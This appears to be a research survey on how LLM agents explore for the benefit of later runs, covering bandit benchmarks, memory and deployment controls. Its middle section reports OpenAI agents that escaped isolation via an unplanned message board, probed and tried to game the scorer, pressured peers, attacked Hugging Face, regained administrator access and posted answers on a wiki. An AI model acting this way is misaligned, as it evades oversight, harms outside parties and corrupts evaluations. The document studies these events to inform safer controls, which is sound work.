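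*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 on two-armed bandits. With settings that made their output least random, the models chose a clearly better arm 95 to 98 percent of the time. That is close to ideal in this case, but they rarely rechecked the other arm. When both arms gave rewards equally often, the models switched after an unrewarded choice only 3 to 9 percent of the time.

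Raising the randomness made the models switch more often but earn less. On the bandit with a clearly better arm, Gemini's total reward fell from about 74 to 50. Any information that random choices like these add to the record is accidental.

In *TextBandit* (2025), small models chose the best option anywhere from 25 percent of the time (Phi-2) to 89 percent (Qwen3-4B). The larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 38 percent of the time, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Even with the same payoffs, a model's choices can change if one option's name sounds more promising, according to *Semantic Bandits* (2026).

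An average can also hide runs that went completely wrong, such as those in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* where an agent settled on the worse of two peers. *DORA Explorer* (2026) captures such failures by measuring the share of runs in which the agent never picks the best arm in the second half. For a successor that inherits the record of a single run, that share is more informative than the average score.

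Most bandit tests count the reward from every choice, so a model might explore too little because poor choices lower its score. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) removed this penalty by scoring models only on the best result they found within a fixed number of tries. In one task, a model searched a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches looked good at first but did not lead to high rewards. With 60 tries, GPT-5 found a reward worth 77 percent of the maximum, while a simple program that explored partly at random reached 97 percent. Models often committed early to a poor branch.

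Splitting the tries among several independent runs and keeping the best result helped. In these tasks, a perfect searcher would gain nothing from the split, so the improvement suggests that a single run gets stuck. Replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals also helped. Repeated summaries lost information in Liu's experiment, but its agents had to infer hidden rules from scattered observations. A summary is probably less harmful when it mainly has to list the best results so far.

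### Measuring errors from an agent's moves

Park and colleagues built their benchmark to separate failures of exploration from failures of exploitation. An agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and a task may require completing other tasks first. The agent has to find and complete a goal task within a limited number of steps.

At each step, the benchmark identifies which destinations could be useful. If no known task is ready to complete, the agent must explore. If the goal is ready, the agent should go there. In other cases, it can usually either explore or go to a task that is ready. A move is an error if it neither enters a new cell nor brings the agent closer to a useful destination, or if the agent keeps circling through cells it has already visited. Researchers can apply this rule without knowing the agent's strategy.

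Across 13 models, success was closely related to exploration errors (R² = 0.947, with errors on a logarithmic scale) and almost unrelated to exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). The relationship with exploration errors partly follows from the design, since an agent that never finds the goal can't complete it. The best models solved every task.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among them, but Gemini explored more than Claude in the second half of a run. In one example, two return paths were equally long, and Claude took the one through familiar cells while Gemini crossed new ones. Park and colleagues gave neither model a successor, but a successor with access to the log would learn more from Gemini's run, and exploring the new cells added no steps to Gemini's route.

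The benchmark doesn't reward an agent for taking extra steps to help a later run. If the goal is ready but the agent walks back over familiar ground to map the rest of the grid, each step away from the goal counts as an exploitation error. This is reasonable for a test of a single run, but a test that includes later runs would need to count the value of the extra mapping.

### What leads a run to gather something worth storing?

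When Park and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration, its success rate rose from 63 to 80 percent. A sentence favoring exploitation lowered it to 50 percent. In a separate comparison, giving the model an organized record of the map and its tasks raised its success rate from 63 to 93 percent. Most of that improvement came without any instruction to explore more, because the record showed where the model hadn't been.

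Training can also make a model explore less. Ye and colleagues let models explore environments without a task and measured what share of the important objects, places and states each model found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 percent before reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and 18.8 percent afterward. Rewarding the model for completing tasks had apparently taught it to look around less, which would leave less for a later run to use.

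A designer can also reward a model for managing its memory. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a controller that learns which memory operations to perform, such as maintaining old records. The controller gets credit only for the result of the current task, so maintenance may benefit later tasks "without receiving that future credit," as the paper notes. By contrast, LaMer, the training method described earlier, rewarded a reflection for the result of the next attempt.

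Rewarding good notes is still different from rewarding informative actions. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent can take the safe option and write clearly that it gave a reward of 0.5. The agent gives up almost nothing to write this note, and its successor learns nothing new from it. To learn the risky option's reward, the agent has to give up 0.2 in expected reward. A reward only for the quality of the writing gives the agent no reason to try the risky option.

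In many systems, the framework around the model selects what to explore. *APEX* (2026) keeps a map of strategies and the milestones each depends on, adds new branches as the agent finds them, and uses Thompson sampling to choose what to try next. *Learning to Explore* (2026) instead trains a model to write down the information it needs at each step and keep a log of its observations. The model uses this log within the same run, though a later agent could use a copy.

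*From Storage to Experience* treats such "active exploration" as a recent stage in the development of agent memory, in which agents seek out experience worth keeping as well as recording what happens. The survey groups the methods by whether they are driven by rewards for exploring, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks or the reuse of past runs. In each case the designer has built in the search, so the agent gathers information because it is following a procedure, even if the designer's purpose is to help later runs.

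Agents sometimes build the memory themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent, without being told to, created a tool for storing timestamped insights and used it to accumulate knowledge for later versions over many iterations. But storing an insight takes little effort, and the example doesn't show the agent giving up a better result to obtain one.

A shared record may help less than expected when agents can choose between reading it and trying things themselves. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents divided a fixed token budget between learning from peers and acting. They built on their peers' skills, but groups did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens. The paper suggests using training or incentives to help agents better balance observing others and exploring alone.

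### A test that would isolate exploration for successors

None of the results above compares the same agent with and without a successor who could benefit. The safe-or-risky example would be enough for such a test. The prompt states the payoffs and the odds, and the agent chooses once, with no later turns. Researchers keep the model and the options the same and vary three things:

- whether later runs actually receive the record
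- whether the agent knows that they will
- whether the later runs' rewards count toward the agent's own score

The table shows what each explanation predicts. In a fourth condition, the successors face an unrelated task, which tests whether merely mentioning successors changes the choice.

| What the prompt says | Explores only by accident | Explores for its own score | Explores for successors |
|---|---|---|---|
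| Nobody will see the result | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Ten later runs will see the result | Baseline | Baseline | More trials |
| Ten later runs will see it but face an unrelated task | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Ten later runs will see it, and their rewards count toward the agent's score | Baseline | More trials | More trials |

The most important comparison is between the second and third rows. More trials in the second row than in the third would mean that the agent gave up expected reward because the result was useful to someone else. Whether the record actually persists shouldn't affect the choice unless the agent can find out, for instance by checking its files. If agents with the same prompt choose differently depending on whether the record persists, something in the experiment is probably revealing whether it will.

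The researchers should measure the reward an agent gives up by its expected loss of 0.2, because a lucky trial yields a reward of 1 and would look like no sacrifice. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) offers a suitable way to measure the information gained, which is to calculate the reward a perfect exploiter could earn from what the agent discovered. Here, one trial of the risky option raises that reward from 0.5 to 0.65 per successor on average.

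Later agents may gain less from a stored memory than it could provide. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of the full history, the value kept in the stored memory and the value a particular agent gets from reading it. In the paper's example, a project plan depends on two facts. Knowing both avoids an expected loss of 3/8, and a memory that keeps only one can still avoid 1/8. But an agent that uses a default plan whenever a fact is missing gains nothing from that partial memory. Anyone who looked only at later agents' scores would wrongly conclude that the first agent had found nothing useful.

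An agent that takes the safe option in the main test might be ignoring its successors, or it might not see that a trial would help. Models often explore too little even when exploring has no downside. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same agent ten later turns of its own. If it still took the safe option, its choice in the main test would be weak evidence of how it regards successors.

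A positive result could also be misleading, because a prompt that mentions later runs may read like a request to help them. Park and colleagues' results show how much a single sentence can change a model's behavior. Researchers should therefore keep the wording neutral and as similar as possible across conditions, give the options meaningless names, and swap those names between runs.

Varying the number of successors would show how much weight the agent gives their rewards. By the formula in the first section, an agent that makes the trial for ten successors but not for two gives each successor's reward a weight between about 0.13 and 0.67. The test would take little computation because each run consists of a single choice. Researchers would need about 300 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 30 percent in the share of runs in which the agent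 makes the trial.

Even a clear effect would be limited evidence. A model's weights don't normally change during a test, so a successor's reward "counts" only in the sense that researchers state this in the prompt. Earlier training may also have rewarded similar behavior, so researchers would have to control the training too.

No published study appears to have run the full test. Liu's study comes closest in how it handles the record. Its six conditions vary what the writer can read, what the next player receives and whether the agent changes, but not whether a player shares in its successor's score. The study mainly measures how far players get, rather than how much reward they give up to learn something.

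Ilami and Heydari varied how many other agents' past choices each agent could see. In their discovery game, where one agent's trial informs everyone, the group tended to do better when agents saw more. The prompts differed only in the information an agent received about others, so the experiment doesn't compare agents that know others are watching with agents that don't.

The message boards that AI agents used in 2026 provide evidence from less artificial settings, though without these controls.

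## What did AI agents do in 2026 when they could leave each other messages?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test in which agents found a way to leave one another messages. Some then took actions that could ruin their own runs and would mainly inform other agents. This is closer to exploring for others than anything in the previous section, but nobody had set up the controls needed for the test proposed there.

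The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research. They studied the messages and about 1,300 logs of what agents did and wrote while reasoning.

### An unplanned message board

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but they shared an internal service for downloading software, and some agents found they could post messages on it.

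These agents usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. On July 8, an agent with such a task posted the first message on what became the main board, asking for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to find out how the test was scored.

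Most of these messages are weak evidence that agents explore to help other agents. An agent that asks for help is trying to do better on its own task, and one that shares something it already knows gives up very little. Experiments that could make an agent fail its own task are more informative.

### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

Wijk and colleagues call these self-risking experiments, and they found that progress on the board's shared projects often relied on them. In one kind, an agent disabled the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If no easier version appeared, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail at its task.

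In another kind of experiment, an agent left behind a program that would report on the scoring process after the agent submitted its work and stopped running. The agent would never see the report, and it could fail if the program malfunctioned. One agent proposed the idea on July 9, and several others near the end of their runs soon tried it. Most early reports were false alarms, but a few came from the real scorer. Two days later, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, another agent sent back a detail of how the scorer worked, which later experiments used.

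Failed experiments could be informative too. One agent tried to force its own computing environment to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others had concluded that the damage was permanent and posted a warning not to repeat the test. Later agents would not have had this warning if the memory had kept only successful runs.

Agents also organized the search for volunteers. A coordinating agent with a large budget (the amount of work an agent could do before it had to stop) appointed long-running agents as recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run the experiments. A planner would do roughly the same, since an agent that is about to stop has the least to lose.

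Some recruiters pressured other agents. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result would save "hundreds," and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have run the experiment anyway.

### Why did they take the risk?

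Part of the explanation is that many agents thought they had little to lose. They had obtained an answer in a way the rules didn't allow, and they believed the scorer would notice and fail them. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero."

Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 700 other agents, or 0.7 expected passes in total, but would leave the agent that runs it with no chance of passing its own task. By the inequality from the first section, an agent that otherwise had a 1 percent chance of passing should run the experiment if it gives each of the others more than about 0.014 of the weight it gives itself. An agent with a 50 percent chance would need to give each of them more than about 0.71. An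 agent that sacrifices its own chance when it expects to fail anyway may therefore have almost no regard for others.

The agent that had proposed the reports from the scorer behaved as this predicts. It thought its answer would probably pass, and it had prepared a more ambitious experiment to include. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that the experiment had perhaps a 20 percent chance or more of making the answer fail and little chance of helping, so it removed the experiment. This is only one case, and the agent's written reasoning was mostly about its own score.

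The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no check of the kind the agents feared, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Some may have given up a guaranteed pass while believing they were giving up nothing. Their beliefs matter more than their actual losses when judging their motives.

Taking part required little effort, which explains why an agent might not refuse, but not why it took part. One possible reason is that agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of finding a general way to get a passing score, and an agent that was still running could use whatever the others found. It would then be exploring for its own later reward. In a few cases, agents traded offers of help with each other's tasks.

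Interest in the scorer seems to have been the main reason agents joined the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several labels, and the investigators did not check the labels carefully. Most agents in the attack were not clearly sacrificing anything, so the labels don't show why agents volunteered for experiments that put themselves at risk.

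A shared aim is a weaker explanation when the result arrives only after the agent has stopped. One volunteer reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that it would not see the evidence itself, but that sending the report would help its peers and be altruistic. This is the case's clearest evidence that an agent produced information because others would benefit. Still, the agent may have been pursuing the group's goal out of habit, or its stated reason may not have been what led it to act.

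Compliance is another explanation, especially for the recruited agents. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. KAM1196A wrote that it should "obey" the collective. The first volunteers on July 9 had less reason to feel obliged because they were responding to a proposal on the board, not to a recruiter. Agents also often shared findings that had no clear benefit for their own tasks.

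Training may have produced any of these tendencies. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it had trained for, among other things, persistence and collaboration among agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The published figures don't include how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, so this difference doesn't establish that the research model was more likely to take part. The investigators also couldn't study how the behavior arose in training.

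Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents did not seem to free-ride. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, people who could learn from one another's results often left the experimenting to someone else. The agents tended to take up a project from the board without much thought about whether it would help them. But the researchers did not measure how much the same agents would have explored alone, so free-riding could have gone unnoticed.

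### Did the messages help agents launched later?

Most agents that read the messages were already running when others wrote them. After an agent had stopped, they could still use its findings, but they were its contemporaries and not a new generation.

About ten hours after the board began, a newly launched agent with the same task as the board's founder, and a much larger budget, asked the founder for its notes. In something like a handover, the founder sent a file of findings, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Writing the file took little effort, and the founder kept running for a while. New groups of agents joined on July 10 and 11 and could read what was already on the board.

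Some information lasted longer. After July 13, another group of agents found the board and adopted a message-signing method that earlier agents had developed. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents based on a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of its systems. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents left the files for later agents to use.

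Information may also have reached later agents through training. OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a request for it. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that carried the messages, which erased the old ones, but agents set up new boards two days later. OpenAI had trained the research model partly while the earlier messages were accessible. If reading them raised an agent's score, training could have taught the model to look for such channels. Training would have rewarded writing to others only if it also raised the writer's own score, for example by bringing useful replies. Neither published investigation tests whether training had these effects.

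The most direct claim that an agent wrote to its successors is second-hand. In an August letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) quoted a press report that an agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself." In the notes, the agent reportedly explained how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions. It is unclear from the quoted passage how anyone identified the intended readers, or whether the agent gave up anything to write the notes.

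### How far the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) has since asked OpenAI whether it denied the researchers any information they requested.

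They could not run the research model themselves, so they could not repeat a recruiter's request without the pressure or give the model a task it had a good chance of completing.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs, many of which were millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. The reasons behind the messages are therefore much less certain than their existence.

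### Answers left on a wiki

In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported a second case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents had been answering timed questions that required looking things up online.

The authors attributed the posts to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence. Many of the agents used names that referred to OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Visitors from OpenAI's network also began viewing the wiki the day before the posts stopped. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that, before publication, OpenAI said it couldn't meaningfully respond to a report it hadn't seen. SiliconANGLE's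 *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, the day after publication. That confirms that the posts came from OpenAI's agents, but not the authors' account of what the agents were trying to do. Both OpenAI and the authors consider the wiki posts separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Earlier runs helped later ones more directly here. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, and from the second question on they might have only about a minute to reply, so an answer on the wiki could help a lot. *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026), a Russian article about the findings, calls the earlier runs "scouts." The word suggests that they went ahead to help the others, but the posts alone aren't enough to show that.

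An agent also gives up much less by posting an answer than by risking its own task. When an administrator began deleting pages, agents made backup copies, but an agent with more questions to answer might have wanted those pages for its own use. The authors had no access to the agents' private reasoning, and the posts don't show that any agent accepted a worse score to find something out for the others.

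### Why neither case gives a rate

To estimate how often agents explore for others, researchers would need to know how many had the chance to do so at a known disadvantage to themselves, and how many of those declined. Neither investigation provides these numbers. OpenAI selected most of the logs that Wijk and colleagues studied by searching for agents that had used the board, so agents that never found it are largely missing. The investigators describe many experiments in which agents put themselves at risk, but don't report how many agents recruiters approached or how many refused.

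The 1,200 agents read the same messages and urged one another on, so they are not independent observations. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that originated with the same coordinator. If that coordinator had ignored the idea of reporting on the scorer, far fewer agents might have volunteered. Many of the agents also had impossible tasks, so they had less to lose by helping and a reason to look for other agents.

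It is even harder to tell from the wiki posts how common the behavior is, because agents that read answers without leaving any don't appear among them. Researchers counted over 3,700 names, but agents chose their own, so the number of agents may be different. The known total also depends on where people look. Fortune (2026) reported that within days the same group had found similar activity on more websites. OpenAI has its own records, but Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or testing. Even that number would include cases in which agents left nothing for anyone else.

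## How should exploration be controlled during deployment?

Too much exploration leaves people to bear the consequences of trials they never agreed to. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents experimented on a company's systems without its agreement. A developer could try to prevent this by forbidding all exploration, but its agents could then settle permanently on a poor choice, like the diners who gave up on the better restaurant.

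Whether it is worse to explore too much or too little depends on the setting. A company can accept many failed trials when the reward is a click on a website, but even one failure may be too many when the reward is a patient's recovery.

### Exploring before release

A developer can do all the exploring in a test setting and then deploy a fixed policy. Users get only the option that did best in testing, so no user gets a worse result because the agent is exploring.

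This works well if the options differ a lot. If the best two are close, finding the better one may take too long, but stopping early gives up the potential improvement. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem for A/B tests, in which a company tries a new version on a small share of its real users. Suppose a company compares two versions of a web page by the share of visitors who click. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent, it needs about 390 visitors per version, compared with about 39,000 for a difference between 50 and 51 percent.

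A fixed policy also can't adapt when conditions change. If a navigation app always recommends the road that was fastest in testing, drivers' reports will show when that road gets slower, but not when another road becomes faster, because the app sends nobody there.

Freezing a model's weights may not stop it from exploring, because agents trained with meta-RL adapt through memory alone. To prevent this, a developer would have to clear the memory between attempts or train the agent differently. Testing protects outsiders only if the test itself can't affect them, and in July it could.

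### A budget for exploration

Wu and colleagues imagine a company called Zonlex, whose manager wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. They turn this into a constraint on a bandit algorithm. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the default option and α the share of it that the company is willing to lose. After every round t, the total reward so far must satisfy

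r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t.

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each round with the default option adds αμ₀ to it, and a bad trial reduces it.

In the safe-or-risky example, the safe option is the default, so μ₀ = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the total must stay above 0.45 per round. The first trial that might pay nothing is allowed at round 10:

| Round | Choice | Total reward | Minimum total | Budget left |
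|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 9 | Safe | 4.5 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | Risky, pays 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 11 | Safe | 5.0 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

A failed trial at round 9 would have left a total of 4.0, just below the minimum of 4.05. In general, the first such trial cannot happen before round 1/α, regardless of the default's reward, so at α = 0.01 it cannot happen before round 100.

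The wait can remove the benefit of exploring. With only eleven rounds, a trial at round 10 helps just one later user, and the expected total is 5.45, less than the 5.5 from always choosing the safe option. With an immediate trial, the expected total is 6.8. Over 100 rounds, the wait matters much less. The expected total is 63.3 with a trial at round 10, 64.65 with an immediate trial and 50 with none.

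When rewards are noisy, the algorithm needs many trials and can only estimate its remaining budget. A simple approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to choose the default until the budget would cover the worst losses an ordinary bandit algorithm is likely to cause, and then run that algorithm. This makes the upper bound on worst-case regret roughly 1/(αμ₀) times as large, or 20 times in the example.

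Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, mixes the two phases:

1. The optimistic algorithm UCB picks the option it would like to try.
2. Conservative UCB makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward, including this choice.
3. If the estimate is still above the minimum, it makes the choice. Otherwise, it takes the default for that round.

This adds a fixed penalty to the regret bound instead of multiplying it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm that satisfies the constraint can avoid such a penalty in the worst case.

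The designer must also decide what the constraint measures. Wu and colleagues mainly apply it to the average rewards of the chosen options, so bad luck could still push actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward the learner actually receives. A looser rule would require only that the average over many similar tasks stay above 90 percent of the default. The company could then try the risky option at round 4, because it would count the trial's reward as 0.3 instead of 0.

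Budgets are harder to define for tasks with several steps. Suppose a delivery robot tries a new street and gets stuck in a dead end. Switching back to its usual policy doesn't return it to where it would have been, so it may keep losing time. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no learning algorithm can guarantee that its actual reward will never fall behind the baseline's.

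A budget can also allow a large loss all at once. After 1,000 rounds with the safe option, the budget in the example is 50, enough for 111 trials in a row that earn no reward. A daily limit would prevent this. If a company runs many copies of an agent, the copies also need a shared budget and record, or each may use its own budget to repeat the same failed trial.

Budgets work best when gains in one round can make up for losses in another, as with revenue. In a medical trial, good outcomes for earlier patients don't compensate a patient who is harmed later. A budget also only allows exploration, so a myopic agent won't use it unless the designer makes the agent explore.

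### Ending the reward with the episode

A developer can give agents no credit for rewards in later episodes, whether the same agent or a successor acts in them. This is an alternative to limiting the losses a trial may cause.

Removing the credit sacrifices some useful behavior, such as the LaMer model's ability to recover from a failed first attempt. The developer may then need another source of exploration to keep later agents from getting stuck with a poor option.

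The change also doesn't reliably stop exploration. In Rentschler and Roberts's bandit task, exploration continued without such credit. An agent can still explore to earn reward within its current episode, and some of OpenAI's agents had days to do so.

Selecting among models can bring the incentive back, and context swapping may not remove it. Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, but if agents in different copies can read the same message board, a learner may still benefit from what it wrote before the swap.

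### Letting a person choose what to try

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes BoMAI, a theoretical agent that maximizes only the reward from its current episode but still explores. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and the agent can't affect the outside world before then. By that time it has received all its reward for the episode, so it gains nothing from trying to influence the outside world.

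Left to itself, BoMAI would always take the actions that look best for the current episode. Its designers therefore add exploration as a separate rule. Before each episode, the agent calculates its expected information gain, which is how much it expects an exploratory episode to change its beliefs. It then explores with probability

min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant that the designers set. If it explores, a human mentor, who is not the operator, picks every action in that episode.

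The algorithm sets how often the agent explores, and a person chooses what to try. Later episodes can use everything the agent learned in an earlier one, even though the agent's objective in that earlier episode did not include later rewards. A designer can therefore keep a record of what the agent learns without giving it an incentive to improve that record for later episodes.

Exploration fades over time because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. The information it expects to gain in an episode is at least the probability that it explores multiplied by the gain it expects from exploring. That probability is proportional to the expected gain, so the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite sum over all episodes. If this sum is 1, for example, the agent explores on average in at most 100 of the first 10,000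 episodes and at most 1,000 of the first million.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include true descriptions of its environment and the mentor's behavior. To meet this assumption, the agent would have to consider so many possible worlds that no real computer could run it. The result therefore shows only that the parts can work together in principle.

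The agent's exploration also depends on the mentor's judgment. A careful mentor won't knowingly make a dangerous trial, but may never think of the best one. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, not to that of the best possible policy. Mentoring also takes time, although the agent needs less of it as it learns, and several copies of the agent could consult the same person. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the designers could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with the agent, but the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to keep improving.

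In a more practical version, the agent proposes a trial and a person decides whether to approve it. The person can then refuse trials that would harm others, but only if the agent describes the trials accurately. If requests are frequent, people may approve them without much thought. If asking carries no penalty, an agent may ask too often, as Cursor's Composer did when it used clarifying questions to avoid risky edits.

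### Governing the record

A developer can also control what later agents learn from a trial. If agents can write freely in a shared memory, they can pass on useful details, but also mistakes and instructions. An automatic log of each action and its outcome leaves less room for mistakes and instructions, but it omits explanations.

One compromise is for the system to record what the agent did and what happened, and for the agent to add its interpretation in a separate note that later agents treat as a claim to check. In the software-testing example from *The Memory Trap*, the later agent could then have seen that the advice to change the test came from ten outdated tests, not from a test that had found a real fault.

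People can review only a small part of a large record. One person would need about 580 hours to review the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents sent in July, at 30 seconds each. An AI reviewer is faster but may be too charitable, as Wijk and colleagues feared theirs was.

Reviewers should pay particular attention to notes that steer later agents away from an option because, as with the diners' reviews, mistakes in these notes are the least likely to be corrected without intervention.

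Review matters even more before a developer uses the record for training. The developer can delete a bad note, but once a model has been trained on it, removing its effects may require going back to an earlier version of the model. Reviewers don't have to discard failed trials, since the developer can keep them as evidence without rewarding the model for imitating them.

Each entry should also record which run and model version wrote it, what that run observed, and which earlier entries it used. Without this information, later agents may count the same evidence several times. Suppose an agent initially considers every success rate for an option equally likely, so its expected success rate is 1/2. One failure lowers this to 1/3. If ten entries repeat that failure and the agent counts them as ten separate trials, the estimate falls to 1/12, and the agent may abandon a good option because of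 one unlucky result. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the developer can also use these records to find the entries that relied on it.

The evidence for particular rules is limited. Xiong and colleagues compared ways of storing and deleting records, but they measured task success, not whether later agents still explored enough.

Such rules also apply only to records the developer knows about, and agents can create their own, as they did in July. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now has its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. This tests for unofficial channels, but it can reveal only the ones those models find.

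### Did the users agree to take part?

Deployed systems often test new actions on their users. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* argues that even experiments meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on people, because they systematically vary what users experience. Its argument covers automated experiments run by algorithms that balance exploration and exploitation.

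Companies run large numbers of experiments on their users. According to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, Google was running over 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's Bing was in about fifteen on any given day.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from the ethics of research on human subjects to automated experiments. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimizing the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. They consider these ethical questions urgent because large populations depend on systems, such as transportation and healthcare, where such experiments may be run.

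Consent is particularly hard to get when an algorithm chooses the experiments. In an ordinary trial, researchers can describe the treatments, the risks and the end date in advance. A bandit algorithm keeps changing how often it uses each option and may never stop, so a company can't tell users exactly what they are agreeing to. But the company can tell them what kinds of changes the system may make and how much they could lose.

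Asking for consent can also slow learning. If one user in ten agrees to a trial in the safe-or-risky example, the first volunteer is, on average, the tenth user to arrive, so the delay is about the same as with the 10 percent budget. Volunteers may also differ from users who refuse, so their results may not apply to everyone. Users who refuse still benefit from the volunteers' trials, which is the free-riding problem again.

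People might find it easier to agree before they know who must go first. If eleven users arrive in random order and the first tries the risky option, each can expect 6.8/11, or about 0.62, instead of 0.5. But the user who goes first expects only 0.3, and may reasonably object if nobody asked beforehand.

Meyer (2015) argues that running an experiment without consent can sometimes be more ethical than imposing an untested choice on everyone. She and Christopher Chabris use the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to object to experiments but not to untested innovations. A company that gives all its users a new design on a manager's intuition exposes them all to the risk and may never find out whether the old design was better.

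This is a good argument for comparing two options that the company could reasonably have given to everyone. It is much weaker when one option already looks worse, as the risky option does in the example, because the user who tries that option gives up expected reward for other people's benefit. The argument also doesn't apply to people outside the service, such as Hugging Face's staff, who had no relationship with the system that was experimenting.

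Transparency may matter to users even when a trial does them little harm. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports that nearly 40 percent of users value transparency most in social-media experiments, a larger share than chose any other factor, including the research's purpose and its impact on users. He doubts that transparency, informed consent and accountability will be enough on their own. According to *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, medical research has had formal ethical rules for decades, but social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without institutional checks.

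### Who bears the cost of exploring?

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Without future users, there would be no reason to give the current user anything but the option that looks best.

They also show that one group's presence can make another group worse off. In their example, a navigation system chooses between two bridges without knowing their travel times. The majority, 95 percent of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom bridge, but 5 percent of them can use either.

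Suppose the system favors options it is uncertain about. If it serves everyone, it soon has good data on the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to learn more. If it serves only the minority, it soon has good data on the bottom bridge and sends the drivers who have a choice over the top bridge instead. The majority's presence therefore makes these drivers worse off when the top bridge is faster and better off when the bottom bridge is faster.

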